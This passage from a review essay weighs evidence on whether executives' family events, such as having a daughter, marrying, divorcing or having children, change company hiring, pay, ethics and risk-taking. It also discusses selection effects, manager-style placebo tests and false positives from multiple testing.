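A baby has no career from which her father could learn about discrimination, and she won't be looking for a job for two decades, so self-interest is an unlikely motive too. Ronchi and Smith contrast this with research finding that US legislators with sons of draft age were less willing to support conscription, but only until their sons were too old to be called up. The Danish managers' behaviour looks more like a lasting change in what they noticed or cared about, though this is an inference from whom they hired, because the registers don't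 measure attitudes.

When managers became fathers for the first time, women's position improved if the child was a daughter and stayed the same if it was a son. This suggests that having a daughter made these managers more likely to hire women, rather than that having a son made them less likely to.

The researchers detected no effect on company performance. Value added per employee rose by about 3,400 kroner, or 1% of the average, and the 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8,600 kroner to a rise of about 15,500. A large gain or loss is therefore unlikely, but a change of two or three per cent in either direction remains plausible.

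How far this carries over to a large company depends on what its chief executive controls. Unlike the manager of a twelve-person workplace, the head of a company with 50,000 employees interviews few of the applicants, and a personnel department may have set the hiring rules years earlier. The chief executive could change those rules, with far greater effect than any Danish manager could have, but these data can't show whether having a daughter would lead him to do so.

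When the Danish managers later changed jobs, those who had had a first daughter tended to move to companies where women already earned relatively more. If American executives do the same, fathers of daughters will end up running companies with better ratings even if they change nothing after they arrive.

### Failed replications in politics

While the evidence on managers was improving, the finding on legislators failed to replicate. Green, Hyman-Metzger, Sood and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting a Natural Experiment*, examined voting in 20 Congresses: the four Washington had studied, the eight before them and the eight after. They found no daughter effect in the earlier or later Congresses. The members Washington had studied voted more liberally if they had daughters, and continued to do so throughout, but other members did not. Green and colleagues concluded that the original result was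 "a statistical aberration".

Costa and colleagues had already reported in 2019 that the effect was missing from more recent Congresses. They suggested that party loyalty had become too strong for family to have an influence. If so, the effect should have been easy to find in the 1980s and early 1990s, when members broke with their parties more often, but Green and colleagues did not find it then.

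A chance correlation between legislators' daughters and their votes can persist for years, because a legislator's politics and number of daughters both change little over a career. If the liberals in one cohort happen to have more girls than the conservatives, the correlation will recur across their votes. Even thousands of votes by the same legislators add little evidence that the correlation is more than chance, because the imbalance arose only once, when the children were born.

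Ordinary voters show little sign of an effect either. Lee and Conley (2016), in *Does the gender of offspring affect parental political orientation?*, used survey data from 36 countries to compare parents by the sex of their first child and found no difference in party identification or political ideology. In earlier studies, daughters had apparently moved British parents to the left and American parents to the right. Lee and Conley considered publication bias a plausible reason for the contradiction. If many researchers have data on children, and journals prefer striking results, the published studies will include many chance findings.

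Clayton, de Kadt and Dumas (2022), in *Daughters Do Not Affect Political Beliefs in a New Democracy*, asked more directly about women's rights. Using surveys of more than 7,500 South Africans, they found no clear effect of a first-born daughter on views about abortion, gender equality or hiring women. The only estimate close to significance was in the conservative direction. Of the 14 earlier studies they counted in Western countries, 11 had reported that daughters made parents more feminist or more left-wing.

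These results do not all count equally against the findings on managers. Lee and Conley's result is the least relevant, because a man can hire more women without changing his party. The South African result is more relevant, but Clayton and colleagues suspect that daughters change parents' views only where parents see real opportunities for women. Denmark would meet that condition, and Ronchi and Smith found larger effects, often about twice as large, among younger managers and after more recent births. But that explanation does not account for the US Congress, where the effect was absent even in the 2010s.

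The failure in Congress most weakens studies that compare different people. Cronqvist and Yu have two decades of ratings but only 416 executives, so a chance link between daughters and outlook among those men would appear year after year, as it did among the legislators in Washington's study. Following companies through a change of chief executive does not remove this link, because the difference is between the men, not the companies. The same concern applies to the study of 224 judges. A single significant result makes such a chance link unlikely, but less so when it is one of many attempts to find a daughter effect.

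Ronchi and Smith's study is much better protected because it compares each manager with himself. The politics research still casts some doubt on their explanation. If having a daughter rarely changes what people believe about women, it is less obvious why it should change whom they hire. The closest comparable test, by Wu and colleagues on company founders, included only about 100 births, too few to settle the question. A study in another country with good registers could settle it.

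The evidence on gender equality consists of one strong study and several weak ones. A first daughter probably leads some male managers of small Danish workplaces to hire slightly more women. A daughter may plausibly also change how the head of a large company treats women, but this is much less certain.

### Ethics beyond the treatment of women

The rating that Cronqvist and Yu used covers much more than women's careers. They argue that women on average care more about other people's welfare than men do, and that a father takes on some of his daughter's preferences. On that view, a daughter should also make him more careful about pollution or the treatment of staff. When they broke the rating into its parts, the link with daughters was strongest for diversity, but it also appeared for the environment and employee relations.

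No study with a stronger design supports this wider claim. Ronchi and Smith looked only at personnel and company performance. They cite earlier Danish research in which male chief executives paid their employees less after becoming fathers, though the cut was smaller after a daughter. That hardly suggests that children make executives more generous in general.

The judges provide a partial test of whether daughters make people broadly more liberal or more caring. If they do, the effect should also appear in cases unrelated to sex discrimination. Glynn and Sen checked a random sample of about 3,000 appeals cases on all subjects and found no significant difference between judges with and without daughters. They also found none in criminal cases, where a protective parent might have been harsher on defendants. But the estimates across all subjects ranged from 1 to 4 percentage points with a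 standard error of about 3, so the study could have missed a moderate general effect.

Niszczota and Białek (2021), in *The effect of gender and parenting daughters on judgments of morally controversial companies*, tested the wider claim by experiment. They recruited Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so the participants were not executives. In the first study, 634 people used a seven-point scale to rate how morally appropriate it would be to invest in seven controversial industries (known to investors as "sin stocks"), including tobacco, gambling, fur and weapons, and in seven ordinary ones, such as construction and shipping. The researchers then took the difference between each person's average ratings for the two groups.

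Men with daughters marked sin stocks down by about half a point more than other men did (−0.48, with a standard error of 0.22). Sons had no such effect. In the second study, 782 people said how willing they would be to move to a job in a controversial industry for 25% more pay. Fathers of daughters were about as willing as other men (−0.12, with a standard error of 0.20). Women were more reluctant than men in both studies.

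The investment result is shaky, and Niszczota and Białek call the effect on men fragile. Part of the difference arose because fathers of daughters rated the ordinary industries more favourably. When the researchers analysed ratings of five controversial industries alone, the effect for men fell to a quarter of a point and was no longer significant. It was also not significant among participants with a single biological child, a cleaner comparison but a smaller sample. Unexpectedly, mothers of daughters were more tolerant of sin stocks than other women.

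People can disapprove of a tobacco investment in a survey without sacrificing anything, whereas turning down a 25% raise would mean losing a lot of money, although both choices here were hypothetical. Executives' ethical decisions are usually more like the job offer, because somebody has to give something up. The second study may have been too small to detect a modest effect, but it doesn't support the idea that daughters make men forgo money on principle. The case for a broad ethical effect therefore rests almost entirely on Cronqvist and Yu's ratings, which are not enough to establish it.

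### Daughters and corporate risk-taking

A few researchers have asked whether daughters also make executives more cautious. In *Do CEOs Who Are Raising Daughters Reduce Company Risk-taking?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied Chinese companies not owned by the state from 2000 to 2019. Companies whose chief executives had daughters took less risk than those whose chief executives had only sons. They were also less prone to overinvest and better at avoiding financial crises.

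This correlation comes from comparing different executives, so it has the weaknesses already described. A child's sex is also hard to treat as random in China. For most of this period the state restricted family size, many rural couples could have a second child only if the first was a girl, and some parents aborted female fetuses. An executive with only sons may therefore differ from one with a daughter in background and in how much he wanted a boy. The difference could also arise because sons make fathers bolder, not because daughters make them more careful, since Chinese parents often expect to help a son buy a home before he marries.

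Feng and colleagues found that the association was stronger among female chief executives. This fits poorly with the usual explanation, that having a daughter helps a man see the world from a woman's perspective, because a mother already has that perspective. The Chinese result probably has a different cause from the one that led Danish managers to hire women.

Studies of people who do not run companies have had conflicting results. Niszczota and Białek describe a hospital study by Pogrebna, Oswald and Haig, in which expectant mothers and fathers became more risk-averse after learning that their baby was a girl. The study measured the same people before and after the news, so it is better evidence of a change than the Chinese comparison, but it covers parents' own attitudes rather than corporate decisions. Glynn and Sen cite work by Bogan that found the opposite among male investors, who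 moved money from bonds into shares when they had daughters.

The evidence on risk is weaker than the evidence on hiring, and it is mixed. Researchers could improve it by repeating Ronchi and Smith's comparison with debt or capital spending as the outcome. For now, knowing that an executive has a daughter helps little in predicting how much risk the company will take.

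## The case that family events change incentives rather than values

A family event can change an executive's decisions without changing what the executive wants. Someone with a fixed dislike of risk may behave differently after a divorce that takes most of their savings, or once a third child depends on their salary, because a bad year at work would now do more harm to their finances. In expected utility theory, the executive's utility curve keeps its shape and only the payoffs change. A board can offset an incentive with a better contract, and the incentive disappears when the circumstances behind it do, whereas a change in values should last longer.

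### Marriage and the competition for partners

Roussanov and Savor (2014), in *Marriage and Managers' Attitudes to Risk*, start from the idea that single people compete for partners and that richer people do better in this competition. In their model, a man's satisfaction is

*u* = *s* × log(1 + *c*),

where *c* is what he can afford to buy and *s* is how desirable his partner is. For a married man, *s* is fixed. For a single man, it depends on how his wealth ranks against that of his rivals, so a successful gamble raises both *c* and *s*. He will therefore take some gambles that a married man with identical tastes would refuse. This holds if *s* rises in a straight line with wealth or faster. If it levels off among the rich, the model gives no clear prediction.

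The model also predicts that an unmarried executive will favor risks specific to his own company over market-wide risk, because a rising market makes his rivals richer too and leaves his rank unchanged.

Roussanov and Savor used directories, regulatory filings and press reports to find the marital status of the chief executives of large American companies from 1993 to 2008. They counted executives as single unless they found evidence of a marriage, and about 20% were counted as single. The table compares companies run by single executives with those run by married ones.

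| What the comparison adjusts for | Share-price volatility | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% higher | 69% higher |
| Industry, year and the executive's characteristics | 16% higher | about 45% higher |
| The same, plus the company's characteristics | 3% higher | 10% higher |

Most of the raw gap arises because single executives tend to run smaller, younger and faster-growing companies. The remaining difference in volatility is entirely in company-specific risk, as the model predicts. The effect on investment is weaker among older executives, who presumably have less to gain from a future marriage.

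The researchers also followed the same companies over time and found that when a company's own volatility rose, married executives cut investment the next year and single executives did not. Lasting differences in how much companies invest can't explain this result, but differences in temperament could, if bolder people are more likely to stay single.

### Using divorce law to address selection

One way to rule out temperament is to compare executives before and after they marry. Roussanov and Savor found only 76 who had married while in office, many of them just after starting the job or just before leaving it, so they used state divorce law instead.

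In nine states, including California and Texas, divorcing spouses split everything they acquired during the marriage equally. Elsewhere a judge decides the division. Chief executives are usually richer than their spouses, so equal division makes divorce more expensive for them, and some may put off marrying as a result. A bold temperament may also keep an executive single, but it should not determine which divorce law applies. Roussanov and Savor therefore used the differences in state law as an instrumental variable. They first predicted each executive's chance of being single from the law in the company's home state and other characteristics, then tested whether companies took more risk where that predicted chance was higher.

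Executives in equal-division states were about 4.9 percentage points more likely to be single, compared with an overall rate of 16.2% in the sample. Data from the 2000 US census support the reasoning. People in these states were generally less likely to be single, but this was less true of high earners, doctors and lawyers. The pattern was similar among self-reported chief executives, but not quite statistically significant. The effects on volatility and investment were larger in the second step than in the simple comparison.

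The method works only if divorce law affects company risk solely by influencing whether executives are married, which is doubtful. California, Texas and Washington have many technology and energy companies. Roussanov and Savor adjusted for industry and for each state's income and job growth, but a software company near San Francisco may still take more risks than one in Ohio. The law also affects executives who are already married, because it changes how much they would lose in a divorce. Either problem could explain the larger effects in the second step, although Roussanov and Savor attribute them partly to correcting errors in their record of who was single.

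Even if marriage reduces risk-taking, it may do so by changing the executive's preferences. Roussanov and Savor acknowledge that a married executive may take on some of a spouse's preferences, and that married men tend to have lower testosterone, which other researchers have linked to less risk-taking. They found no conclusive evidence favoring either preferences or incentives as the explanation. The best argument for incentives is that single executives took more company-specific risk but no more market risk, since a person who simply minded risk less would probably accept more of both. However, a 3% difference in volatility is weak support for that inference.

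### How a divorce settlement changes the stakes

In *The Impact of CEO Divorce on Shareholders*, a summary of their Stanford research note, Larcker, McCall and Tayan (2013) suggest that a divorce could affect a company in at least three ways. It could reduce the executive's control by transferring shares to the spouse, reduce the executive's energy and concentration, or change the executive's attitude to risk.

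An executive who loses half of their shares could become either more or less willing to take risks. They lose fewer dollars when the share price falls, so they have less reason to worry about risk. But they are also poorer, and poorer people are usually less willing to gamble a given sum. Losing stock options also removes a reason to take risks, because options gain value when the share price swings more widely.

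Much depends on which assets the spouse receives. Suppose an executive has $60 million in company shares and $60 million in cash and property, and the spouse is due half of the total.

| Settlement | Company shares left | Other assets left | Share of wealth lost if the share price falls 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the divorce | $60 million | $60 million | 5% |
| Spouse takes half of everything | $30 million | $30 million | 5% |
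| Spouse takes the cash and property | $60 million | None | 10% |
| Spouse takes the shares | None | $60 million | 0% |

If a divorcing couple split every asset in half, an executive who cares about percentage losses has no reason to change the company's plans. But if the spouse takes the cash and property and the executive keeps the company shares, the executive's whole fortune depends on one company, which gives the executive more reason to avoid risk.

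In *Love or Money*, Neyland (2019) tested these possibilities on 80 divorces among 4,385 chief executives of large American companies between 1992 and 2008. The divorces came from court records, news reports and biographical websites. Some are probably missing, especially in states such as New York that keep divorce records private. These omissions would tend to make the measured effect too small.

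In the year of the divorce, company-specific share risk was 0.022 lower than that of other companies, after adjusting for size, profitability, debt and other factors. Neyland measures this risk by squaring the part of each monthly return that market-wide factors do not explain and adding up the results. The sample average is 0.085, and a fall of 0.022 would move a company from the median to around the 30th percentile. The result held when Neyland compared each company with itself over time. The effect on the median company was smaller, so the fall probably occurred mainly at companies that were already risky.

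Around the divorce, the value of the executives' shares and options rose by about as much as it did for similar executives who had not divorced, which suggests that spouses mostly received cash, property and other assets. If so, the divorce left the executives with a larger proportion of their wealth tied to the company, as in the third row of the table.

This explanation implies that executives with plenty of cash should react less. Neyland split the sample by salary and bonuses over the previous three years and found almost no fall in risk among the better-paid half. Among the other half, risk was still lower the year after the divorce. But pay is a rough guide to savings, and the best-paid executives tend to run the largest companies, where one person's troubles may matter less.

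Distraction explains the evidence less well. Profits, sales and share returns did not clearly fall in the year of the divorce. Risk also fell less in states where divorces are slow and costly, even though a longer process should distract executives more.

The evidence that the executives made their companies safer is weaker. Neyland found no significant change in acquisitions, borrowing, hedging or capital spending, but did find changes in the steadiness of cash flow, overheads and the accounting adjustments that managers can influence. The executives may have smoothed their companies' results without giving up any risky projects. A divorcing executive may also respond to incentives by keeping good news quiet until the settlement is final, which would make the share price less volatile for about a year without any loss of appetite for risk.

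Executives' average pay rose by more than $2 million between the year before divorce and the year after, with salary up by about $150,000, bonus by $260,000, share grants by $450,000 and option grants by $1.23 million. Among similar executives who had not divorced, only share grants rose significantly. Neyland interprets the increase as boards restoring the incentive to take risks. The new options did reward volatility more, by about $20,000 for each extra percentage point of annual share-price volatility, but this seems small compared with a settlement that may run to tens of millions.

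Larcker and colleagues ask whether a board should make a divorced executive "whole" in this way. If divorce changes only incentives, the answer depends on whether the extra pay costs shareholders less than the caution it prevents. Some executives may have persuaded friendly boards to replace what they had lost. Neyland did not find larger pay increases at companies with weak oversight, but a study of only 80 divorces could easily miss a moderate difference.

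### Pay after a child is born

A child brings about two decades of expenses, and many fathers feel a duty to provide. *Fatherhood and Managerial Style* (Dahl, Dezsö and Ross, 2012) examined whether this affects how chief executives divide a company's money. It used Danish records from 1996 to 2006 on 10,655 private companies with at least ten employees. During that time, 1,383 male chief executives had 1,592 children. The study compared the same employees' wages under the same executive before and after a birth.

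| After the birth of | Employees' real pay | Executive's own real pay |
|---|---|---|
| Any child | −0.2% | +4.9% |
| A son | −0.4% | about +6% |
| A daughter | No change | +3.5% |

The cut is about 555 kroner, or $100, a year per employee, and it would mean a slightly smaller raise. At a company of average size, with 86 employees, the savings would come to about 48,000 kroner. The executive's raise is worth about 34,000 kroner. The sums are close enough to suggest that the money moved from the employees to the executive, though this is a rough calculation from averages.

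The results for first-born children do not fit a simple transfer of pay from employees to the executive. When an executive's first child was a daughter, women's pay rose by 1.1% and men's by 0.6%, and the executive's own pay also rose. When the first child was a son, women's pay rose by 0.8% and men's fell by 0.5%. Dahl and colleagues therefore argue that every child makes a father keep more for his family, but that a first child also makes him value women more and a first daughter makes him more generous to everyone.

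Dahl and colleagues' evidence is stronger for changed values than for changed incentives. A newborn's sex is close to random in Denmark, so the difference between the effects of sons and daughters is probably real. But a daughter costs about as much to raise as a son, so incentives alone do not easily explain that difference. Incentives more easily explain the rise in the executive's own pay after a child of either sex, but they say they cannot establish that the birth causes it. Executives choose when to have children, and some may wait until they expect a raise. Fathers may also work harder after a birth and earn the increase.

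Even the evidence about values is not entirely consistent. Ronchi and Smith found no improvement for women when a manager's first child was a son. Their result may differ from other findings because they studied hiring and relative earnings in smaller workplaces.

### Family size and the fear of dismissal

Liao, Nguyen and Pawlina's *Family to Firm Expansion* (2022) gives the most explicit account of how children could change an executive's incentives. Its five-step model assumes that a chief executive with more children has more to lose from being fired and less time to give to the job.

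1. The executive chooses how much to invest (*I*), how much effort to make (*a*) and how risky to make the company (*σ*).
2. Luck, *x*, then affects profit, which is log(*I*) × (log(*a*) + *x*). The larger *σ* is, the more widely *x* can vary.
3. Shareholders see the result and decide whether to keep the executive. Firing costs them *cI*, which grows with investment because a larger company is harder to hand over and some projects depend on the person who started them.
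4. An executive who stays receives a salary and a share of the profit. One who is fired suffers a loss of *m*eⁿ, where *n* is the number of children and *m* sets the scale.
5. Effort also has a personal cost, which is proportional to √(1 + *n*). The executive weighs all of this in advance when making the choices in the first step.

Shareholders keep the executive if luck is at least

(*w* − *cI*) / ((1 − *κ*) log(*I*)) − log(*a*),

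where *w* is the salary and *κ* is the executive's share of the profit. A higher *I* makes firing more expensive, so shareholders will put up with worse results. An executive who fears dismissal therefore has a reason to invest more than is good for the company.

Reducing risk also protects the executive's job. Suppose luck is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*, and shareholders fire the executive if it falls below −1. Cutting *σ* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of dismissal from about 16% to about 2%. But more risk helps an executive whose expected result is already below the threshold, because only a gamble could save the job.

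Liao and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra, so they searched over many numerical values. In nearly all cases, more children led to more investment, less effort and less risk. However, the assumption about dismissal is strong. Because *n* is an exponent, an executive with three children loses about 20 times as much from being fired as one with none, while effort is only twice as burdensome. Nobody has measured the loss from dismissal or the burden of effort.

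To test the model, the researchers found family information for 432 of the 1,312 people who led S&P 500 companies between 1998 and 2018. The table shows the difference associated with each additional child.

| Outcome | Average | Difference per extra child |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending as a share of assets | 4.5% | +0.2 points |
| Chance of capital spending above 10% of assets in a year | 9.7% | +1.1 points |
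| Chance of an acquisition in a year | 34.3% | +1.7 points |
| Volatility of earnings per share | 0.475 | −0.010 |

The extra investment appears to have been poor value. For each additional child an executive had, a dollar of new capital spending added about 39 cents less to shareholders' wealth, relative to other companies in the industry. Investors also reacted worse to acquisitions announced by executives with more children. The link between children and investment was stronger where the chief executive also chaired the board, as would be expected if these executives were protecting their jobs at shareholders' expense.

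In the model, executives with large families spend heavily on capital projects and acquisitions because they are cautious and want to make themselves hard to fire, even though the spending looks bold. Roussanov and Savor interpret the lower investment of married executives as caution too. There is therefore little support for a general claim that family life makes executives invest less, or more.

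The evidence for lower risk is the weakest part of the study. Earnings volatility falls by only about 2% of the average, and each volatility figure covers the previous five years. If an executive was appointed recently, their predecessor was in charge for much of that period.

A larger problem is that the study compares different executives rather than the same executive over time, because an executive's number of children rarely changes in office. Liao and colleagues found that investment rose when a company appointed someone with more children than the predecessor, but a board planning to expand may have wanted a different kind of person. The study also doesn't record the children's ages. Many executives in their fifties have grown-up children, who would need much less of their money and time than the model assumes.

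If incentives are the explanation, a spouse's job should matter a great deal. In the model, a second income reduces the financial harm of being dismissed, but a spouse with a demanding career can do less at home, which leaves the executive with less time. These two effects on investment could cancel out. Liao and colleagues note that more couples now both work and share childcare, but neither they nor Roussanov and Savor include the spouse's employment in their statistical comparisons, so the results don't distinguish executives with working spouses from sole earners.

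### Legislators with sons of draft age

The clearest evidence that a family stake can change a powerful person's decisions comes from the US Congress. McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017), in *No Kin In The Game*, studied votes on conscription between 1917 and 1974, a period that includes both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. Only men could be drafted, so a legislator with a 20-year-old son had a personal stake that a legislator with a 20-year-old daughter did not. The main sample contains 140 votes and 2,287 legislators.

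Legislators with a draft-age son were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, which received 58% support on average. The age limits changed between proposals, so a legislator's son could be eligible under one but not another. Comparing the same legislator's votes with and without an eligible son gave almost the same result, 6 to 11 points. This comparison protects the finding from the problem that undermined Washington's work on daughters in Congress.

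Having a son in danger might also have changed what legislators knew or believed about the human cost of war. McGuirk and colleagues tested this by comparing legislators' support for conscription before and after their youngest son became too old to serve. A legislator who had learned something about war should have remained opposed to conscription. Instead, support was 12.7 points higher one year after the son passed the age limit than one year before. Support did not change significantly when an only daughter passed the same age. Legislators with draft-age sons were also no less hawkish on military votes unrelated to the draft.

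Legislators' personal stake in the draft outweighed some of their career interests. During the First World War, when conscription was popular, those with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election.

The return to normal is good evidence against a lasting change in values, but it does not rule out emotion, since a father who feared for his son would also feel relief once the danger had passed. The study shows that people in power can act on a private stake and then stop, but the stakes for executives are usually much smaller, because few business decisions put an executive's child at risk of death.

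### Telling changed incentives from changed values

The most useful way to distinguish incentives from values is to see whether an executive's behaviour changes back once the incentive ends. If he is protecting his job because he has school fees to pay, he should stop once his youngest child is earning, but if fatherhood has changed what he cares about, the change in his behaviour should last. None of the studies of chief executives described here followed them that long. At Danish workplaces whose managers had a first daughter, the gap in women's pay was still there after eight years. This favours the values explanation, but those daughters were still too young to have left home.

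If executives are responding to incentives, their response should grow with the amount of money at stake, while a change in values need not. Divorce had a larger effect on executives with less cash pay, but bereaved executives did not react more when the inheritance was larger relative to their pay. Prenuptial agreements offer a sharper test, because a valid one limits what an executive can lose. If money is the reason for the caution, executives with such an agreement should react less to a divorce. These agreements seem to be rare, though. Neyland cites a survey in which only about 3% of people earning over $100,000 had one.

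Incentives explain why a father would raise his own pay, but not why he would make a decision that brings him no gain, such as hiring a woman instead of a similar man at the same cost. Some Danish managers seem to have done this straight after the birth of a first daughter. A researcher looking for changed values should therefore study decisions like these rather than investment or pay, which self-interest easily explains.

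The timing of an executive's response is of limited help in telling a change in incentives from a change in values. Incentives change as soon as an executive expects the event, so a response to a divorce could begin when the couple separate, and a response to a child could begin during the pregnancy. Values are more likely to change through living with the child. But a father's values may also start to change before the birth, and public records seldom show when a marriage began to fail.

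Better data on executives' wealth would help most. Neyland had to infer the cost of each divorce from shareholdings and salaries, and Liao and colleagues could not tell a rich executive with three children from one who depended on a salary. The economist Bo Becker has already used Swedish tax records to measure chief executives' personal wealth. If researchers linked such records to divorces and births, they could test whether executives who lost the same share of their wealth changed their companies in the same way, whichever family event caused the loss.

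## The case that selection and chance explain the findings

Anxiety, new values and new incentives can change a company only if its chief executive has real influence over what it does. Sceptics doubt that most chief executives have that influence. They argue that boards pick executives to carry out plans the boards already have, and that researchers who compare enough companies in enough ways will find some links to private life by chance. Most of this criticism concerns research on executives in general, but it also applies to studies of life events, because they use the same company accounts and much the same statistics.

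### Departures the board did not choose

When a board fires its chief executive and the company then borrows less, the successor may have changed the policy, or the board may have wanted less debt and hired someone to deliver it. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, tried to separate these explanations by studying departures that the board had not chosen. Their summary of an earlier draft, posted by Small (2011) as *Managers Who Lack Style*, describes data on 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007. They treated a departure as outside the board's control if the executive died or left because of ill health and, in some tests, if the executive retired normally.

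Fee and colleagues measured the spread of policy changes after executives left, because an average could hide them. If cautious executives replace bold ones at some companies and bold executives replace cautious ones at others, debt will rise at some and fall at others, and the average may not move. But the changes in either direction should be larger than usual. The study found no such increase after departures outside the board's control, though company policy did change by abnormally large amounts after departures the board had chosen.

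If replacing an executive leaves a company's investment roughly unchanged, it is hard to believe that a bereavement, which changes the executive only in some respects, cuts capital spending by a sixth.

The argument has a gap, though, because a board that unexpectedly loses its chief executive may look for someone similar, and policy would then stay the same even if the executive had mattered a great deal. This problem doesn't arise when a bereaved executive stays in office, since no one is replaced. Fee and colleagues also accept that managers can matter. The changes after chosen departures were larger where a company could probably draw on more candidates, which suggests to them that boards hire people for a particular style and that the style then has an effect.

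A larger sample of deaths has since weakened the sceptics' position. *Good and Bad CEOs*, a working paper by Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023, revised May 2026), covers 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012. Fee and colleagues had 109. Jenter and colleagues also separated 152 sudden deaths from 297 that followed signs of ill health, and compared each company with a similar one from the year before the death to two years after it.

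After a chief executive's sudden death, return on assets fell by an average of only 0.1 percentage points, which agrees with the earlier finding. But the changes varied more than usual, by an extra 1.3 points in either direction for return on assets and 3.9 points for profit margins. Some companies did much better without their chief executive and others much worse, and investors seem to have known which would do better. The third of companies whose shares did worst after the news were 8.5 percentage points more likely than similar companies to fail within three years, while the third whose shares did best were 5.7 points less likely to fail. If executives made no difference, share prices in the first few days after a death should not have predicted which companies were more likely to fail.

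Jenter and colleagues found no unusual change in the average or spread of operating performance after deaths that followed an illness. Fee and colleagues had pooled the two kinds of death, which may be why they missed the effect.

The newer evidence supports executives' influence on profit more strongly than their influence on risk. The policies that changed by an unusual amount after sudden deaths were sales growth, dividends and cash holdings. Jenter and colleagues also examined capital spending and debt but do not single them out as having changed unusually.

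### How boards come to hire risk-takers

Some companies hire bold executives because their business is risky. Cain and McKeon (2016), in *CEO Personal Risk-Taking and Corporate Policies*, checked the names of American chief executives against the federal register of pilots and found 179 who had held a licence and 2,931 who had not. Flying a small plane is a good sign that someone likes risk, because it causes about 21.5 deaths per million hours, more than 30 times the rate for driving. Companies run by pilots had more debt, made more acquisitions and had more volatile share prices.

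A pilot's licence is better evidence of a person's attitude to risk than most of the measures in this field, but it doesn't show whether the executive or the board made the company risky. The pilots' contracts also rewarded volatility more than other executives' contracts did, as one would expect if the boards wanted risk and had looked for someone willing to take it. Cain and McKeon got similar results when they compared executives within the same company. That comparison removes lasting differences between companies, but a board may still have picked a pilot when it decided to start buying competitors.

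Boards may also favour risk-takers without intending to. In *Toxic Biases in CEO Selection*, Rau, Wu and Ieong (2025) studied managers whose mothers lived with heavy pollution during pregnancy, which they treat as a chance influence on later attitudes to risk. Companies promoted these managers to chief executive disproportionately often. Before the promotions, the companies had expanded their capacity and were running short of working capital, the money that covers day-to-day operations. One reading is that managers who take risks can look exceptionally able until those risks go wrong.

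Under these executives, companies borrowed more, bought more unrelated businesses, and earned lower returns. When one of these executives died suddenly, the effects reversed. So the companies had selected risk-takers, who then changed how the companies behaved. Selection is a reason to distrust comparisons between executives, but it doesn't mean that executives have no influence.

Marital status and family size raise the same difficulty as a pilot's licence. They may reflect the temperament or way of life that got an executive hired, and they are usually settled before the executive takes the job.

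### Manager style and the placebo test

Researchers use "manager style" for a lasting difference in company policy that they attribute to the person in charge and not to the company. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, produced the best-known evidence for it. They followed about 500 senior managers who had each spent at least three years at each of two or more large American companies between 1969 and 1999. Their equation is, in simplified form,

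policy = (effect of the year) + (effect of the company) + β × (the company's circumstances that year) + (effect of the manager) + error.

The equation could not separate a manager's effect from the company's if the manager had spent a whole career there, so the analysis required managers who had moved from one company to another. It also required each manager's effect to be the same at both companies.

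They then checked how much adding the managers improved the equation's fit. The table gives the adjusted R², the share of the variation that an equation accounts for after a penalty for each extra term.

| Policy or result | Without managers | With chief executives | With chief executives, finance chiefs and other top managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 91% | 94% | 96% |
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 28% | 36% |
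| Debt | 39% | 39% | 41% |
| Dividends | 65% | 71% | 72% |
| Research spending | 78% | 79% | 83% |
| Return on assets | 72% | 74% | 77% |

Even taken at face value, the results show that knowing who the chief executive is does not help explain a company's debt and helps only a little with its acquisitions, where most of the improvement comes from accounting for other managers. Bertrand and Schoar also said that companies do not hire managers at random, so their study did not measure managers' causal effect.

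Chance can produce a table like this one. A company's debt changes slowly, so if it is high one year it will probably be high the next. Average debt over any five-year stretch will therefore differ somewhat from the company's long-run average, whoever is in charge, and a term for one manager's five years will absorb the difference. The penalty in the adjusted R² is then too small, because it is calculated as if each year's unexplained variation were unrelated to the previous year's. Fee and colleagues concluded that the standard significance tests are unsuitable for detecting style.

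Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, repeated the analysis and got generally weaker results. They then ran a placebo test, keeping the company accounts unchanged but randomly assigning managers to companies where they had never worked. The managers could not have influenced these companies, so the manager terms should have been useless, but they worked about as well as they had with the real assignments.

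That result is serious, but the test can miss real effects. In *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model*, Carow (2024) simulated data in which managers affected their companies, then applied the same shuffle. When few managers had changed employer, the shuffled terms kept their explanatory power, so a researcher would have wrongly dismissed real effects. Carow recommends first simulating data with the same structure to work out how far the fit should drop if the effects are real. The placebo test shows that a better fit is poor evidence of style, but it can't show that executives have no style.

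In a more relevant test, Bertrand and Schoar checked whether a manager's habits followed him to his next company. If the first company had one percentage point more debt than its circumstances predicted, the second tended to have 0.40 points more. The figure was 0.49 for acquisitions but only 0.05 for capital spending. When they repeated the test as if each manager had joined the second company three years earlier than he did, all three figures fell almost to zero. The changes therefore came after the manager arrived.

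They concede that a board might decide on a series of takeovers, hire someone known for them and wait for that person to arrive before starting. Fee and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that styles do not carry over between employers. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) used the same disputed method, tracking managers between companies, to study systematic, or market-wide, risk and found manager effects there too, especially at smaller companies.

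If manager style turned out to be an illusion, some life-event studies would be largely unaffected. A before-and-after study of a bereavement assumes that the executive changes and the company follows, which can happen even if executives do not carry a fixed style from job to job. It would be a bigger problem for studies that link a company's risk to some permanent fact about its chief executive.

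### Testing many events against many outcomes

Suppose that no life event has any effect on any company. A researcher tests four events (bereavement, marriage, divorce and the birth of a child) against five outcomes (capital spending, acquisitions, debt, share-price volatility and CSR ratings), which makes 20 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, each has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

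1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64,

or 64%, and the average number of false positives is one. If the researcher publishes only that one, readers will see a single clean result.

Outcomes at real companies are often related, since companies that buy others often borrow to do so, and this usually lowers the probability of at least one false positive. But researchers also choose which years to study, which companies to drop and which factors to adjust for, and each choice is another chance to find an effect that isn't there.

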